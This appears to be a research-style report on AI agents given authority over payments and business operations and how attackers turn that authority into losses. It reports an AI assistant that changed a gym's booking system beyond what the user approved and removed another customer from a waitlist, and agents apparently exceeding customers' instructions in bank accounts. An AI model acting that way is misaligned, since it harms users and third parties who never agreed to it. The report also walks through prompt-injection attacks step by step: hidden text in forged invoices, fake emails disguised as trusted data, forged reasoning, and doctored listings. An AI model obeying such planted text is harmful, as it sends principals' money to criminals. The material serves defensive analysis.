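# AI agents with authority over money and operations, and their exposure to hacking losses

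## What does it mean to give an AI agent authority over money and operations?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can carry out a task in several steps and change things outside the conversation. For example, an agent with access to a shop's bank account can pay the bills due this week, while a chatbot can only tell the owner which ones they are. People and companies now give agents card details, purchasing accounts and the power to change business systems, largely because approving every small action by hand takes up the time an agent should save. Criminals have an interest in the same access, because anyone who deceives or hijacks an agent can use everything it has access to.

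An agent's principal is the person or organization it acts for. The agent's delegated authority is the set of actions it can take without asking its principal again, including whom it can pay and how much. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on agents that work inside people's online accounts, treats the agent as a proxy whose authority comes from the account holder's permission and is limited by it. Delegation ought to work this way, but in practice an agent's software permissions can allow far more than its principal intended.

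Authority is different from skill. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which designers let an agent operate without its user, and treats this as a design choice separate from capability. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised therefore has more autonomy than a very able one that must ask before each step. For finance, *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) draws the line at the power to start or shape a transaction. That can include a crude script with access to a wallet, but it excludes a sophisticated customer-service bot that cannot commit its owner to anything. This seems the right line for estimating losses, although skill also affects how easily a stranger can fool the agent.

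### How text becomes a payment

A language model only produces output, such as text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, says that "the model never runs anything on its own". To let a model act, a developer gives it descriptions of the available tools, for instance a payment tool with fields for the recipient's account, the amount and a reference. When the model outputs a request for that tool with the fields filled in, ordinary software attaches a credential (a password, card token, key or session that lets its holder act on an account) and sends the instruction to the bank. The bank moves the money and returns a confirmation, which the software passes back to the model. The model may then request another tool, and the loop continues until it makes no more requests.

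The bank checks the credential but has no access to the conversation behind the request, so a payment based on a forged invoice can look just like one based on a real invoice. A thief who copies the credential can bypass the agent and any limits that exist only in the agent's software.

An authorization check can also serve as a safeguard between a payment request and its execution. It is ordinary software, outside the model, that compares each request with fixed rules. Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, argue that a model's reasoning should never by itself confer the power to pay. A model's behavior varies with its context, whereas a payment system must either approve or reject each payment. Writing "follow company policy" into the model's instructions is not enough if the same model controls whether payments reach the bank. Ordinary access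 control is not enough either, because it only determines whether an agent may use the payment system. An agent with that permission can still propose the wrong amount or recipient.

The rules for such a check take a few standard forms. A mandate is a signed record of what a principal has authorized an agent to buy or pay. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) uses the term more broadly, to include the agent's goals, the duration of the task and the principal's tolerance for risk. A spending cap limits how much an agent can spend per payment or per period. An allowlist is a fixed list of permitted recipients or actions, and anything not on it is refused.

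These rules are harder to apply than they look. A cap on each payment does not limit the total, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents on blockchains, describes how a series of individually valid payments can exceed what the principal intended. *Provable Authority* (2026) gives an example in which a company's agent has $5,000 left of its monthly allowance when two requests for $4,000 arrive at the same moment. Either request is within the allowance, but both will pass if the system checks them against the same balance, so it has to set money aside for one before it judges the other. Later in the example, the agent proposes paying $50,000 to a new vendor. That request goes to a manager, whose approval covers only that payment and does not change the agent's standing limits.

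A computer-use agent operates a screen and browser by clicking and typing, rather than through a payment tool with set fields. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, points out in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that such an agent can take any action a person could take there. The agent's authority is therefore whatever the open session allows, which few people could list in full.

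All of these agents read material that other people wrote, such as invoices, emails, and web pages. Prompt injection is text placed in such material to make the agent treat it as an instruction.

### The steps of delegation

Researchers graded automation long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote undersea operation. Feng and colleagues' five-level scale tracks the role left to the user, from operator at the lowest level to observer at the highest. For agents that handle money, it is more useful to track what the agent can do to the account. Alqithami (2026) took this approach in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, a review of 317 works on agents that use blockchains, the shared ledgers that record cryptocurrency transfers.

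The same approach works for an ordinary firm. Take a small business that receives 2,000 supplier invoices a year, none for more than £1,000. That makes about eight every working day and at most £2 million a year. The owner could hand the work to an agent in five steps:

1. Reading accounts. The agent sees balances, invoices and past payments and can change nothing. A hijacker learns who the suppliers are, what they charge and when the business pays them, which is most of what a convincing forgery needs. False data is a risk even here, because the owner may act on a wrong report.

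2. Recommending. The agent tells the owner which invoices to pay, and the owner types in each payment. A hijacker still needs the owner's hand, but a supplier's "new bank details" now arrive through the business's own software instead of in a stranger's email.

3. Preparing an action for approval. The agent fills in the payee, account number and amount, and the owner presses a button. The hijacker now controls the details, and the owner's attention is the last barrier. Alqithami notes that this protection is only as strong as the clarity of the preview and the user's ability to judge it.

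4. Acting within limits. The agent pays any invoice up to £1,000 by itself. A hijacker no longer has to get anything past a person. The rules now determine the damage, through the size of the cap, the number of payments and the list of permitted recipients. Alqithami's phrase for the benefit is "bounded loss under compromise": the limits hold even if an attacker controls the agent completely, as long as something outside the agent enforces them and the rules have no gaps.

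5. Acting at discretion. The agent decides whom to pay, how much and when. It might look for new suppliers or move money between accounts. A hijacker can reach whatever the credential reaches, possibly the whole balance and any overdraft. Alqithami recommends keeping the signing key out of the agent's hands at this level, with a switch that halts all payments at once.

Suppose the owner lets the agent act within limits, paying all 2,000 invoices, each up to £1,000, without approval. In the simplest version, the £1,000 ceiling is the only rule, with no daily spending limit and no list of approved suppliers. One false payment then costs at most £1,000. Twenty false payments before anyone reads the bank statement cost up to £20,000, and the rules don't limit how many the agent can make.

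On paper, removing the approval button is the largest increase in the agent's authority on the list. Its effect in practice depends on how carefully the owner was reviewing payments. IMDA warns of alert fatigue and of automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine proposes. An owner who has approved several hundred correct payments in a row may no longer be reading them. In that case, a tight cap and a short allowlist could well protect the business better than the approvals did.

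Businesses do not always know which step they are on. Jordan Mauriello, chief technology officer of the IT company SHI, says in IT Brew's *AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card* that people open up permissions to solve one specific problem and then forget to close them. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries describe a scenario based on this habit, in which an organization gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only on the day the agent goes live. An attacker later takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all of that access, which is enough to alter contracts and approve payments.

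### Payments and operations

Authority over payments lets an agent move money. Authority over operations lets it change the systems a business runs on, such as databases, cloud services, customer accounts and equipment. A payment request includes an amount, so an authorization check can compare £900 with a cap of £1,000. A command to delete a database includes no such amount, and it may look much the same whether the target is a test copy or the only record of the year's orders.

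A routine request can also include a harmful operation. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an organization gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting the record of what passed through the firewall.

Authority over operations can also be graded. Dayos, an automation company whose practice IMDA describes, scores each type of IT request by the severity of a mistake, whether someone can undo it, and whether a human could realistically review it. Its agent handles about 60 percent of requests without an engineer, including password resets. It diagnoses another 30 percent but needs an engineer's approval to act, and it does not handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes and the release of new software to live systems. This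 scoring works better for errors than for attacks, because if an impostor obtains a password reset, the company can reset the password again but cannot take back the files the impostor copied in the meantime.

An agent with authority only over operations can still affect where money goes. Suppose the invoice business had a second agent that could edit supplier records but had no access to the bank. That agent could redirect every later payment meant for a supplier by changing the supplier's account number, and no spending cap would apply to the edit.

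### Which payments can be reversed

The size of a loss depends partly on whether the money can be recovered, which varies widely by payment type. Card payments give the payer the most help. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, notes that credit and debit cards carry legal protections and that card companies have a process for disputing purchases.

Most of the relevant bank transfers in the UK go through Faster Payments, a near-instant system. According to *How Faster Payments work*, a page from its operator Pay.UK, nobody can cancel a payment after sending it. The sender's bank must follow an industry procedure to help recover money sent by mistake, and many banks check the recipient's name against the account before the payment is sent. Pay.UK examined 21 months of single immediate payments for *Pay.UK's work on Certainty of Fate to support A2A retail transactions* (2025). It found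 that the receiving bank gave a final answer on every payment, within guidelines that allow 10 to 15 seconds at most, and rejected only 0.2 percent of them.

Cryptocurrency transfers are the hardest to undo. The FTC warns that they typically cannot be reversed and that the payer usually gets the money back only if the recipient returns it.

If the invoice business pays its suppliers by bank transfer, as many would, a false £1,000 payment is final before the owner could plausibly notice it. A bank may later refund the owner, but that shifts the loss to someone else without undoing the payment.

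Operations vary just as much, including in how easily they can be undone. IMDA contrasts booking a meeting, which an agent can rebook, with emailing outsiders, which is hard to undo. Actions that create a contract or sale are also hard to undo because other people have begun to rely on them.

### Three causes of loss

Reports of "AI-driven" losses often run together three things that call for different remedies.

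An attacker may misuse the victim's agent through prompt injection or a compromised tool, as in the procurement scenario. In this pattern, which security specialists call a confused deputy, someone without permission gets a trusted program to use its own permission for them. In the invoice business, an attacker could send a forged bill containing text that the agent treats as an order to pay. The payment goes out under a genuine credential, and the agencies warn that audit logs in such cases look legitimate, which delays detection.

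An attacker may instead use his own agents, even against a victim that has none. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reports that malicious actors build AI models into their operations to scout targets, develop attack tools and analyze stolen data. If the invoice business employed a human bookkeeper, an attacker could still use an AI-written email to trick that person into paying a false bill. Limits on agents' authority would not prevent that loss.

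An agent can also make a mistake without an attacker being involved. ABC News reported in August 2026 that an AI assistant had changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym permitted. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. The user had asked for the result but had not approved these methods, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited the case as an example of misaligned goals and unintended behavior. The invoice agent could similarly pay the same bill twice. That mistake usually costs less than a theft of the same size, because a real supplier has the money and has reason to return it to keep a customer.

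One incident can have more than one cause. If a criminal's agents sent doctored invoices to thousands of businesses whose own agents read them, the loss would belong under both of the first two headings. Errors and attacks can also be hard to tell apart afterwards. If £1,000 has gone to an unknown account and the log shows a normal payment by an authorized agent, the owner may not be able to tell whether somebody tricked the agent or it misread an account number.

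## How much authority do agents have today, and who refuses it?

Most consumer agents on sale in December 2026 can prepare a payment, but a person has to confirm it. They can read bank balances and email, and some can sign in to websites, write to people and choose what to buy. OpenAI and the card networks plan to let agents pay by themselves within limits. Several large US banks refuse to let outside agents log in to customer accounts at all.

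### What current products can do

Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, can read users' financial accounts and make recommendations, but it can't move money. Hong (2026) explains in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* that users connect their accounts through Plaid, a company that links bank accounts to other firms' apps. Muse then bases its recommendations on their balances, transactions, investment holdings and mortgage details. It has more freedom outside finance, where it can send emails and book travel. An attacker who hijacked Muse could learn how much money a household has and email the household's contacts in the user's name, without touching the bank account.

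Scalable Capital, a German bank, allowed slightly more in August when it opened its investment platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Customers can ask these assistants to analyze a portfolio, set up a savings plan or place a trade. Hong reports that customers have to approve trades and that the assistants cannot make payments or withdraw money. The ban on withdrawals is probably the better protection, because it holds even if the customer approves everything without reading. A hijacked assistant could still propose a bad trade, but it could not move money out of the account.

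The authority of OpenAI's Dots is harder to determine because it depends on the task. A Dot is an assistant inside ChatGPT that keeps working between conversations, using a browser on OpenAI's computers. According to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026), it can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. OpenAI first sold Dots to subscribers paying $100 a month and opened them to $20 subscribers on December 2.

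Dots also look for work without being asked. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a Dot that notices a TV the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. The Dot checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Before that approval, it has already read the purchase record and decided what to pursue.

Since December 2 a Dot can also sign in to websites with the user's saved passwords. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a guide based on OpenAI's help pages, the user approves each login and has to take over from the Dot for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money. OpenAI has designed Dots to ask before making a payment or a booking.

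Users can loosen some of these limits by choosing what a Dot can do on its own, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. Notebookcheck describes three settings for the websites it may open. By default, the Dot asks before opening each new site. The second setting lets ChatGPT check the address and stop only if something looks unsafe. The third allows every site, which OpenAI advises against. Even on an approved site, the user confirms each booking and payment.

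How well these confirmations work under attack depends on what enforces them. A hidden instruction might cause a model to skip the confirmation, and OpenAI acknowledges that its defenses against prompt injection reduce the risk but "do not eliminate it". OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a separate check before a Dot acts, which should help if the same text cannot fool both the model and the check.

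ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on November 13 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, controls payments more strictly. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the process. The user adds a card once. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The card network issues a payment token only after this approval. The token stands in for the card and has its own number, security code and expiry date. Neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card. OpenAI also keeps a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy, which makes this a simple kind of mandate.

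A model cannot supply a fingerprint, so Wallet's check does not depend on the model behaving well, though it does depend on the user reading the screen. The check covers only purchases made through Wallet. Many shops store a customer's card and accept orders from anyone signed in to the account, so a Dot signed in to such a shop might be able to pay without Wallet. The customer would then be relying on the Dot to ask first.

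A Dot would save the small business with 2,000 supplier invoices a year less time than its owner might hope. It could read the invoices as they arrived and compare them with earlier ones, but the owner would still have to take over for each of the about eight bank transfers a day. The Dot's role would be roughly that of an agent at the recommending step, with better preparation.

### Payments without a button

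Visa and OpenAI described a looser arrangement in June 2026. Shopping agents would eventually go from preparing payments to completing them without the user checking out each time, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). Users would set spending caps, restrict which merchants an agent can pay and decide which purchases need approval. Visa would handle fraud detection, refunds and chargebacks (reversals of disputed card payments).

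Five months later, OpenAI launched Wallet with a security check on every purchase. Constantin reports that OpenAI still expects users to eventually hand purchases over to agents entirely, with limits on spending, categories or time periods. These limits are still planned, so the June announcement is poor evidence of how much authority shopping agents have today.

Mastercard's program, Agent Pay, also gives agents tokens in place of card numbers. In March 2026 the Spanish bank Santander used it to complete a live purchase by an agent. That one purchase shows that a bank's working systems can handle such a payment, but it is little evidence of whether customers want to make them.

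### Agents inside companies

Companies can acquire agents without actively choosing to. Since November 18, Dots have been available to eligible customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version for large organizations, unless an administrator opts out. Each member of a workspace can create one. A firm with 200 eligible employees could have 200 Dots, each with access to whatever its user has connected, before the finance department has reviewed any of them.

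This matters most in accounts payable, the department that pays a company's suppliers. A clerk's Dot might read the mailbox where invoices arrive and draft the replies. Even without payment authority, it could influence which bills the clerk pays. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that OpenAI also plans to give Dots their own email addresses, so that users can forward messages they want help with. If those addresses accept mail from strangers, an attacker could write to the agent directly.

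Paying invoices is further off, at least in OpenAI's products. Axios lists business invoice payments among the uses the Visa arrangement could eventually support, along with coding agents that buy computing power or access to other companies' software as they work. The coding agents' purchases may be a more natural place to start, since the sums can be small and the coding task already determines what the agent needs.

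Treasury work means managing a company's cash, for instance by moving a surplus into an account that pays more interest. It depends on bank transfers, which OpenAI requires Dot users to make themselves. A company could let an agent watch its balances and suggest a transfer, but the agent would still only be making recommendations.

### How many people use them

The usage figures for these products count people with access rather than payments by agents. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) puts ChatGPT's users at 1.2 billion a week. Nearly 100 million were paying by the end of September, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). Individuals need a paid plan to use Dots, so the number of paying users is the better guide to how many could have one. Even fewer people can use Wallet, because it requires an eligible US card. It was open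 only to $100 subscribers until December 2, when OpenAI extended it to US subscribers paying $20.

OpenAI's earlier attempt at shopping is a reason to be cautious about demand. Inquisitr reports that OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in the fall of 2025 and soon moved away from it. By March 2026, the company had replaced it with a redesigned service for finding and comparing products. People may be happy to let an AI help them choose a product but still prefer to buy it themselves.

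Cost has also held agents back. OpenAI initially offered Dots only on its more expensive plan, partly because they use so much computing power. The company now sends some tasks to cheaper models, and says one of them, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks, according to Forlini. As the price falls, more people will be able to leave an agent running all day, whether or not they let it spend money.

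Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, warned in September that AI assistants could cause a new kind of bank run by constantly comparing interest rates and moving customers' money to wherever it earns most. The warning appears in 财联社's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026), a Chinese financial news report on the banks' restrictions. The average US checking account pays about 0.1 percent a year, or about $10 on $10,000, while some online banks and investment platforms pay 3.3 to 5 percent, or $330 to $500.

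Charles Scharf, who runs the US bank Wells Fargo, called the fear completely exaggerated because customers can already move their money online easily. He is right that better rates are nothing new, but many people never get around to moving money out of a poor account, and an agent would not have that problem. The forecast depends on agents having the authority to transfer money out of an account without the customer, which neither Dots nor Scalable Capital's assistants currently have.

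### Passwords and limited tokens

Much of the dispute over access is about whether an agent logs in to an account as the customer or uses a token that the bank has issued for that agent.

Suppose the owner of the invoice business gives an agent the password to the firm's online bank. The agent enters it on the login page, perhaps with a one-time code from the owner. The bank starts a session, and the browser stores a cookie, a small file that identifies the session on every later page. The agent can then use whatever the owner could use without a further check, which might include old statements, the list of payees and the form for a new payment. The bank sees the owner's account in use, possibly from an unfamiliar computer. To stop the agent, the bank may have to block the login, which would lock the owner out too.

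To get a token, the agent's maker sends the owner to the bank's own website, where the owner signs in and chooses which accounts to share and for what purpose. The bank then issues the token, a long string of characters tied to the maker, those permissions and usually an expiry date. The agent's software sends the token with each request, and the bank checks the request against the permissions. If the token only allows reading, the bank rejects a request to transfer £1,000, even if an attacker has fooled the model into making it. The owner or the bank can cancel the token without changing the password.

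Dots use saved logins. Xcelcor notes that, according to OpenAI, the AI model never sees the passwords of people who use the password manager 1Password, so a malicious web page cannot trick the model into revealing them. But once the user approves a login, the Dot's browser stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the site's cookies in ChatGPT's settings. Until then, an attacker who controls the Dot can use the account without the password.

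Payment tokens apply the same idea to cards. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, a technical standard for merchants and their payment processors, makes each delegated payment single-use. Once the original purchase has gone through, a thief can't use a copy of the token, unlike an ordinary card number, which they could try at many shops.

How much a token limits an agent depends on the permissions attached to it. A token that allowed transfers of any size to anyone would be nearly as dangerous as a password.

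### Banks that refuse outside agents

Banks' public objections began in September 2026, when six major banks warned that AI shopping agents could create new fraud, privacy and payment risks (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks*). In October the dispute moved to the banks' own accounts.

Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told investors on October 13 that the bank would not let just any outside agent in, because "that's just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". The bank had $5.1 trillion in assets at the end of September, so its policy affects a large share of the market. He added that there could be thousands of such agents and that customers who let one into their account are responsible for that decision. A later section covers whether those customers are legally liable.

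A JPMorgan spokesperson described a narrower policy to Hong. The bank refuses access when it detects an outside agent using credentials obtained from a customer, but it supports data sharing through open banking providers such as Plaid, which pass on account data with the customer's permission. The headline of Hong's article names Muse among the agents that JPMorgan bars, but under the policy the spokesperson described, a connection through Plaid may well still be allowed.

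Other institutions set slightly different limits. Charles Schwab, a broker that holds $13.3 trillion for its customers, is blocking unauthorized agents from logging in on a customer's behalf. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said on October 14 that the concern was outside agents that use a customer's credentials and operate in Schwab's systems beyond its control, not AI itself. Citigroup does not let outside agents log in to customer accounts or trade directly on its digital platform. Brian Moynihan of Bank of America wants a person involved in the authorization before money leaves an account. Radar Digital's *U.S. banks block AI agents in customer accounts* (2026) also names Morgan Stanley among the institutions that restrict agents.

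Schwab's alternative is the most specific. 财联社 reports that Schwab plans to let outside AI models connect through the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic released in 2024 for linking AI systems to data and tools. The models could retrieve account balances and investment research but could not transfer money. Customers would get much of what Muse offers, and Schwab would decide what an agent can access.

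The evidence that agents have already misbehaved in bank accounts is thinner. Axios reported in October that banks had found agents in customer accounts, some of which appeared to exceed the customer's instructions. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the detections. TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts*, despite its title, acknowledges that there is no confirmed epidemic of assistants emptying savings accounts. Banks also usually have no record of what a customer told an agent to do, so they would have to ask the customer whether the agent exceeded its instructions.

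The banks also have commercial reasons to keep agents out. Schwab is promoting its own assistant, Charley, and banks benefit when customers leave money earning 0.1 percent. The security argument is still valid, because an agent with a customer's password can reach more than it needs and the bank cannot restrict it properly. But the commercial motives are a reason to watch whether the banks offer outside agents a usable alternative, as Schwab says it will.

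### How agent makers have responded

OpenAI has responded by making its agents easier for businesses to accept. Some websites block agents by accident, and fraud systems can mistake an agent's genuine purchase for theft and decline it. OpenAI has published a guide for businesses on letting its agents through and is working with fraud-detection firms, including Forter and Riskified. These steps help with accidental refusals but will not persuade United Airlines, which said in November that it would block agents from booking tickets, or Amazon, which stops them from buying on its site.

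Meta declined to tell Hong whether Muse could still offer financial help if more banks restricted agents. Instead, it pointed to Poppy, a proposed standard it is developing with Sierra, an AI customer service company. Poppy would let a personal agent identify itself to a business, obtain the customer's permission and then work with the business on a task. Sierra's examples range from buying a sweater to applying for a mortgage. Plaid describes its connection to Muse as a secure way for people to share the financial information they choose.

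If agents identified themselves, banks could apply different rules to them, such as a lower limit or an extra check with the customer. At present, a bank may have to guess whether a visitor is an agent from the way it clicks and types. But an agent that identifies itself truthfully can still be acting on a forged invoice. A criminal's agent has no reason to identify itself, so banks would still need ways to detect agents that pose as people. An identification standard also wouldn't oblige anyone to let agents in, and in the short run, honest identification could make them easier to refuse.

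Amazon took this dispute to court in November 2025, when it sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon alleged that Perplexity had entered accounts without Amazon's permission and had disguised the agent as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that an agent working for a customer should have the same access as the customer. In March 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon accounts while the case continued, but an appeals court put the order on hold the same month. The main question, which also matters to banks, is whether an agent needs permission from the company that runs a site as well as from the customer.

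## How does an attacker turn an agent's authority into a loss?

Most attacks on payment agents put false text in front of a model that already has permission to pay. An attacker can also bypass the model by stealing the agent's credential or feeding a false account number to software the agent relies on.

### A forged invoice, step by step

Suppose the small business with 2,000 invoices a year lets its agent pay any invoice up to £1,000 without approval, and keeps no list of approved suppliers. A criminal learns that the business buys its boxes from a particular firm and emails a forged invoice for £940 in that firm's name.

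An attacker can easily reach the agent with an emailed invoice, because a business has to accept invoices from outside. The agent's software converts the email and its attachment to plain text and adds it to the model's input, next to the owner's instructions. That text can include words hidden in white on a white background. A human clerk wouldn't see them, but might notice a blurred logo or a bill that came two weeks early. The agent, however, could compare the sender's address letter by letter with the address on every earlier email from that supplier.

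In the hidden text, the attacker tells the agent that the supplier has changed banks and that the owner has already approved the new account. If the attack works, the model treats this as an instruction and doesn't seek other confirmation. A clerk would be most likely to catch the fraud at this point, because a supplier has no reason to tell a customer's staff what their own boss approved. The clerk could ask the owner or call the supplier on the old number, but clerks don't always make that call. Criminals were faking changes of bank details long before agents existed. This is a form of authorized push payment (APP) fraud, in which criminals trick the payer into sending the money.

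The attacker's text doesn't have to contain an instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that disguise the attacker's text as trusted data. In one example, the body of an email contains punctuation like the marks that separate emails in the agent's input. The model reads the email as two messages, the second apparently from someone the user trusts. The punctuation doesn't have to be exact, because a model interprets it loosely, whereas ordinary software would reject an inexact match.

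In the invoice business, the fake second email might appear to come from the owner and confirm the new account. A clerk would see a single email with some strange text in it, because the clerk's email program shows the sender's name in its own place on the screen. An agent that accepted the false confirmation would still be doing the job the owner gave it, so a defense that checks for stray commands can miss the attack. Choi and colleagues found that the best defenses let through less than 1 percent of instruction attacks but up to half of the disguised data.

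Next, the model requests a payment of £940. This is under the cap, so the authorization check lets it through with the firm's real credential. A clerk typing the same payment into the bank's website might get a warning that the account name doesn't match the supplier. The agent's software may get that warning too, but the warning only helps if the developer set the software to stop the payment when the names don't match. If the software only passes the warning to the model, the attacker could have used the hidden note to explain away the mismatch in advance.

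The money then arrives in the criminal's account within seconds. Even a clerk might miss a single false payment until the real supplier asked about an unpaid bill. But a clerk used to about eight invoices a day would probably stop if twenty arrived in one morning, all with new bank details. An agent that handles each invoice in a fresh session has no record of the earlier invoices unless its software keeps one.

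### Why models confuse data with instructions

A model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, or fragments of text. Labels in the sequence mark which parts came from the developer, the user or a tool such as an email reader. Early models learned to follow instructions without learning which ones to ignore. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026), developers now train models on an "instruction hierarchy", under which a user's request outranks anything a tool returns. But this ranking is only a learned tendency, and no separate mechanism enforces it.

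*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines how well models keep track of the labels. The researchers trained a simple classifier to estimate, from a model's internal activity, which source the model attributed each piece of text to. The training passages were identical except for their labels, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels. The researchers then applied it to a conversation about gardening that included the model's own reasoning.

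With the correct labels, the classifier gave the reasoning passages an average 85 percent probability of being the model's own reasoning. The average was 83 percent when the researchers removed every label, and 85 percent when they labeled the whole conversation as the user's words. The model apparently identified the source of the text by its style.

Attackers can make a planted command more effective by imitating the model's style of reasoning. In another test, Ye and colleagues asked agents to summarize a web page containing a planted command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone rarely worked on most of the models. When the researchers added forged reasoning in the model's own style, it worked in 56 to 70 percent of attempts. In a related test on harmful requests, rewording the forged reasoning to keep its argument but remove its style cut the success rate from 61 to 10 percent.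 These were OpenAI models from 2025, so current ones may do better.

Conventional computers have a similar problem, because programs and data share memory. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) compares prompt injection with attacks that place malicious code in memory and then run it. Operating systems limit those attacks by reserving some areas of memory for data and blocking any code stored there from running. Language models have no widely adopted equivalent.

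*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that models with the current design cannot prevent every prompt injection, because they convert instructions and data into points in the same mathematical space and nothing in the design keeps the two apart. A model could still resist nearly all attacks. The proof also doesn't apply to an authorization check outside the model, which doesn't process the text of, for example, an invoice and so cannot treat that text as an instruction.

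### False shops and doctored listings

Shopping assistants rely on pages that sellers write, and some sellers are fake. Russell & Bromley, a British shoe and handbag retailer, went into administration, an insolvency procedure, in January 2026, and the retailer Next absorbed it. According to a comment by Anna Jones of the scam-checking service Ask Silver, reported by Futurism, this left the brand without an official website while customers were still searching for one. Scammers set up copies of the old shop's site.

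When Ask Silver asked ChatGPT for popular Russell & Bromley purses and bags, the answer included products, prices and links, and some of the links led to fake shops, according to Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results*. *'Poisoned' AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*, a statement from the UK consumer protection body National Trading Standards, adds that such sites took payment for goods that never arrived and that AI recommendations were bringing them hundreds of visitors a day. It gives no figure for how many visitors paid.

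A simple explanation for the problem is that ChatGPT searched the web and found the copies, which were among the few sites claiming to sell the brand. Retail Gazette reports that the copies appeared as linked sources, which is consistent with this. If so, the scammers only needed a convincing website that a search would find, which is much easier than corrupting a model. National Trading Standards instead attributes the problem to criminals "poisoning" AI models, and cites research on planting malicious documents in training data, but the published evidence doesn't show that anyone did this to ChatGPT.

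ChatGPT didn't pay for anything in this case, so the shoppers still had a chance to notice an odd web address or a price that was too low. An agent with a card could have bought a £150 bag from the same site without exceeding a £200 spending cap. An allowlist of known shops would have blocked the purchase.

Genuine shops can also carry doctored listings. In one test from *MobileProbe* (2026), a study of agents that operate phone apps, a user wants one set of temporary tattoos and asks the agent to stop at the payment page. Promotional text in the product description led the agent to order two. The user could still have caught this before paying, and the extra cost was small, but the attack required only control over the product description, which sellers normally have.

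### A valid signature on an unwanted purchase

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a standard for purchases by agents. It uses signed mandates so that a shop or payment company can verify that the user authorized a purchase and that nobody altered it afterwards. In *Whispers of Wealth* (January 2026), Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta attacked the steps before the signature.

Researchers built a shopping system with four agents, one each to find products, represent the shop, process payments and hold customers' details. All four ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models. In the ranking tests, the customer always wanted basketball shoes for outdoor use. The system recommended suitable shoes in ten normal runs. The researchers then hid an instruction in one product's description, as a dishonest seller might, and that product came first in all ten runs. In six of them, the ranking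 clearly contradicted something the customer had asked for, such as a preferred brand.

The researchers also played a dishonest customer who tried to talk the system into revealing other users' data. The system did so in two of ten runs and made a partial attempt in three more.

Neither attack broke a signature. A signature shows that the user approved a particular basket of goods, but not why those goods were in it. Suppose a customer wants the best outdoor shoes under £100, and a doctored listing pushes a poor £95 pair to the top. The customer trusts the recommendation and signs. The amount, the shop and the signature all pass verification, so anyone who investigates a complaint will find nothing wrong in the record, even though the customer never meant to buy a poor pair.

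The study used a single model, hand-written attacks and only ten runs per condition. Two exposures in ten runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6 to 51 percent. Debi and colleagues measured rankings rather than completed purchases, and in the version of AP2 they built, the user reviews the basket and approves the payment. Their result shows that a seller can control what a customer sees first, but not that the seller can take the customer's money.

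A newer version of AP2, released in April 2026, can remove that review. The user signs a set of constraints and leaves, and the agent later signs the specific purchase with its own key. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) catalogs 48 threats to this version and rates eight as high risk in at least one arrangement of the system. The researchers found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. Like the earlier study, the paper concludes that valid signatures don't guarantee that the user intended the purchase. If the customer has signed for "outdoor shoes under £100" and left, the poor £95 pair satisfies every constraint.

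### False details from other agents

An agent that hires another agent has to find out who it is dealing with and where to send the money. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026), a study from Ariel University in Israel, examines the software that handles these exchanges. It covers AP2; CoralOS, a server that coordinates agents; and uAgents, Fetch.ai's toolkit for building agents. Louck counts 33 flaws, one of which combines three others.

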